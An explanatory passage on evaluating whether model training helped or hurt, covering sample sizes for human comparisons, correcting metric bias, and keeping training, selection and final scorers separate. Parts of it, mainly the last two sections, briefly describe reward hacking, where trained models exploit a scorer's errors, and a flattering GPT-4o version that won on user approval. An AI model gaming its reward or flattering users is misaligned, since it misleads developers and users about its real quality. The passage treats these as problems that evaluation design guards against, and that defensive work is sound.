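Suppose a developer wants to know whether training has made a model worse. People compare outputs from the old and new models, and the new one should win 50% of the time if nothing has changed. If its true win rate is p, the number of judgements needed is about

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (0.5 − p))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline.

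| True win rate of the new model | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 190 |
| 45% | 780 |
| 48% | 4,900 |

At two minutes each, 780 judgements take 26 hours. Ties don't count toward the 780, so if people see no difference in 30% of cases, the developer needs about 1,100 comparisons. Many published evaluations are much smaller. With 50 judgements, as Garcia-Estrada and colleagues had for each language, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a decline only if the win rate has dropped to about 31% or lower.

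### Combining human ratings with metric scores

A metric can compare thousands of pairs of outputs cheaply, and a smaller set of human judgements can correct its errors. Suppose a metric picks the better output 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. If the new model's true win rate is p, its measured win rate is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), so a measured rate of 48% means a true rate of 45%. The metric's errors have shrunk the gap from an even split from 5 points to 2. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 4,900 metric comparisons, which is usually affordable.

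The correction is harder if the metric favours the new model's style. Suppose the metric is right 80% of the time when the new model's output is better, but only 60% of the time when the old model's output is better. A new model with a true win rate of 45% then appears to win 58% of the time. The developer has to estimate both error rates from human judgements of these two models, because the rates can differ for other pairs.

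*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical model that makes this correction and allows for uncertainty in the error rates. The paper tests the model on chatbots, summaries and translations. Without correction, the metrics agreed with the human evaluation on only about half of the pairs of systems. In 23 to 33% of cases they showed a significant difference where the human evaluation showed none, and in 7 to 19% they ranked the wrong system higher.

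In their procedure, people rate a small batch of outputs for each pair of systems, and the program stops requesting ratings for a pair once the difference is clear. On average, this needed 40% of the original human ratings. The same procedure needed 43% without any metric and would have needed 38% with a simulated ideal metric, so nearly all of the saving came from stopping early on easy pairs.

Stopping early also has a drawback. For translation, 35% of the verdicts were differences that the full human evaluation had not found significant. Deriu and colleagues attribute these to the extra data from metrics, but the rate was the same without metrics. A more likely cause is that the program tested repeatedly and stopped at the first clear result, which increases the probability that the result is due to chance.

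Human ratings can also help build a better metric. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 48 existing metrics and criteria written by a language model, then uses regression to find the combination that best predicts a set of fewer than 100 human ratings. For product descriptions, the combined metric had a rank correlation of 0.38 with new ratings, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary language-model judge. For travel plans, a version based on GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of −0.03, worse than the judge's 0.20. With so few ratings, a developer should set some aside to check that the new metric works at all.

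### Separating training, selection and the final verdict

The safest arrangement is to train with one scorer, choose checkpoints and settings with another, and have people do the final evaluation. Training exploits the first scorer's errors, so its score is a poor measure of the trained model's quality. Selection exploits the second scorer's errors too, but much less. MINTADJUST, which tries to correct the inflated score afterwards, barely improved the ranking of systems on average.

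The second scorer should have different training labels and a different underlying model from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with another reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking.

If the best achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of preference comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found, then splitting 100,000 comparisons evenly between two scorers lowers that gain by only about 3%. The developer also has to train and run a second model.

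The human check needs new inputs each time, because if the developer keeps changing the model and retesting it on the same inputs, the check becomes another form of selection. The check should also measure something other than what training rewarded. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a user trial that measured the same kind of approval as its new training reward.

People's time is the largest cost. Comparing each of ten candidates with the current model would take 260 hours at 780 judgements per candidate, so it makes sense to use the selection scorer first to narrow them down to one or two.
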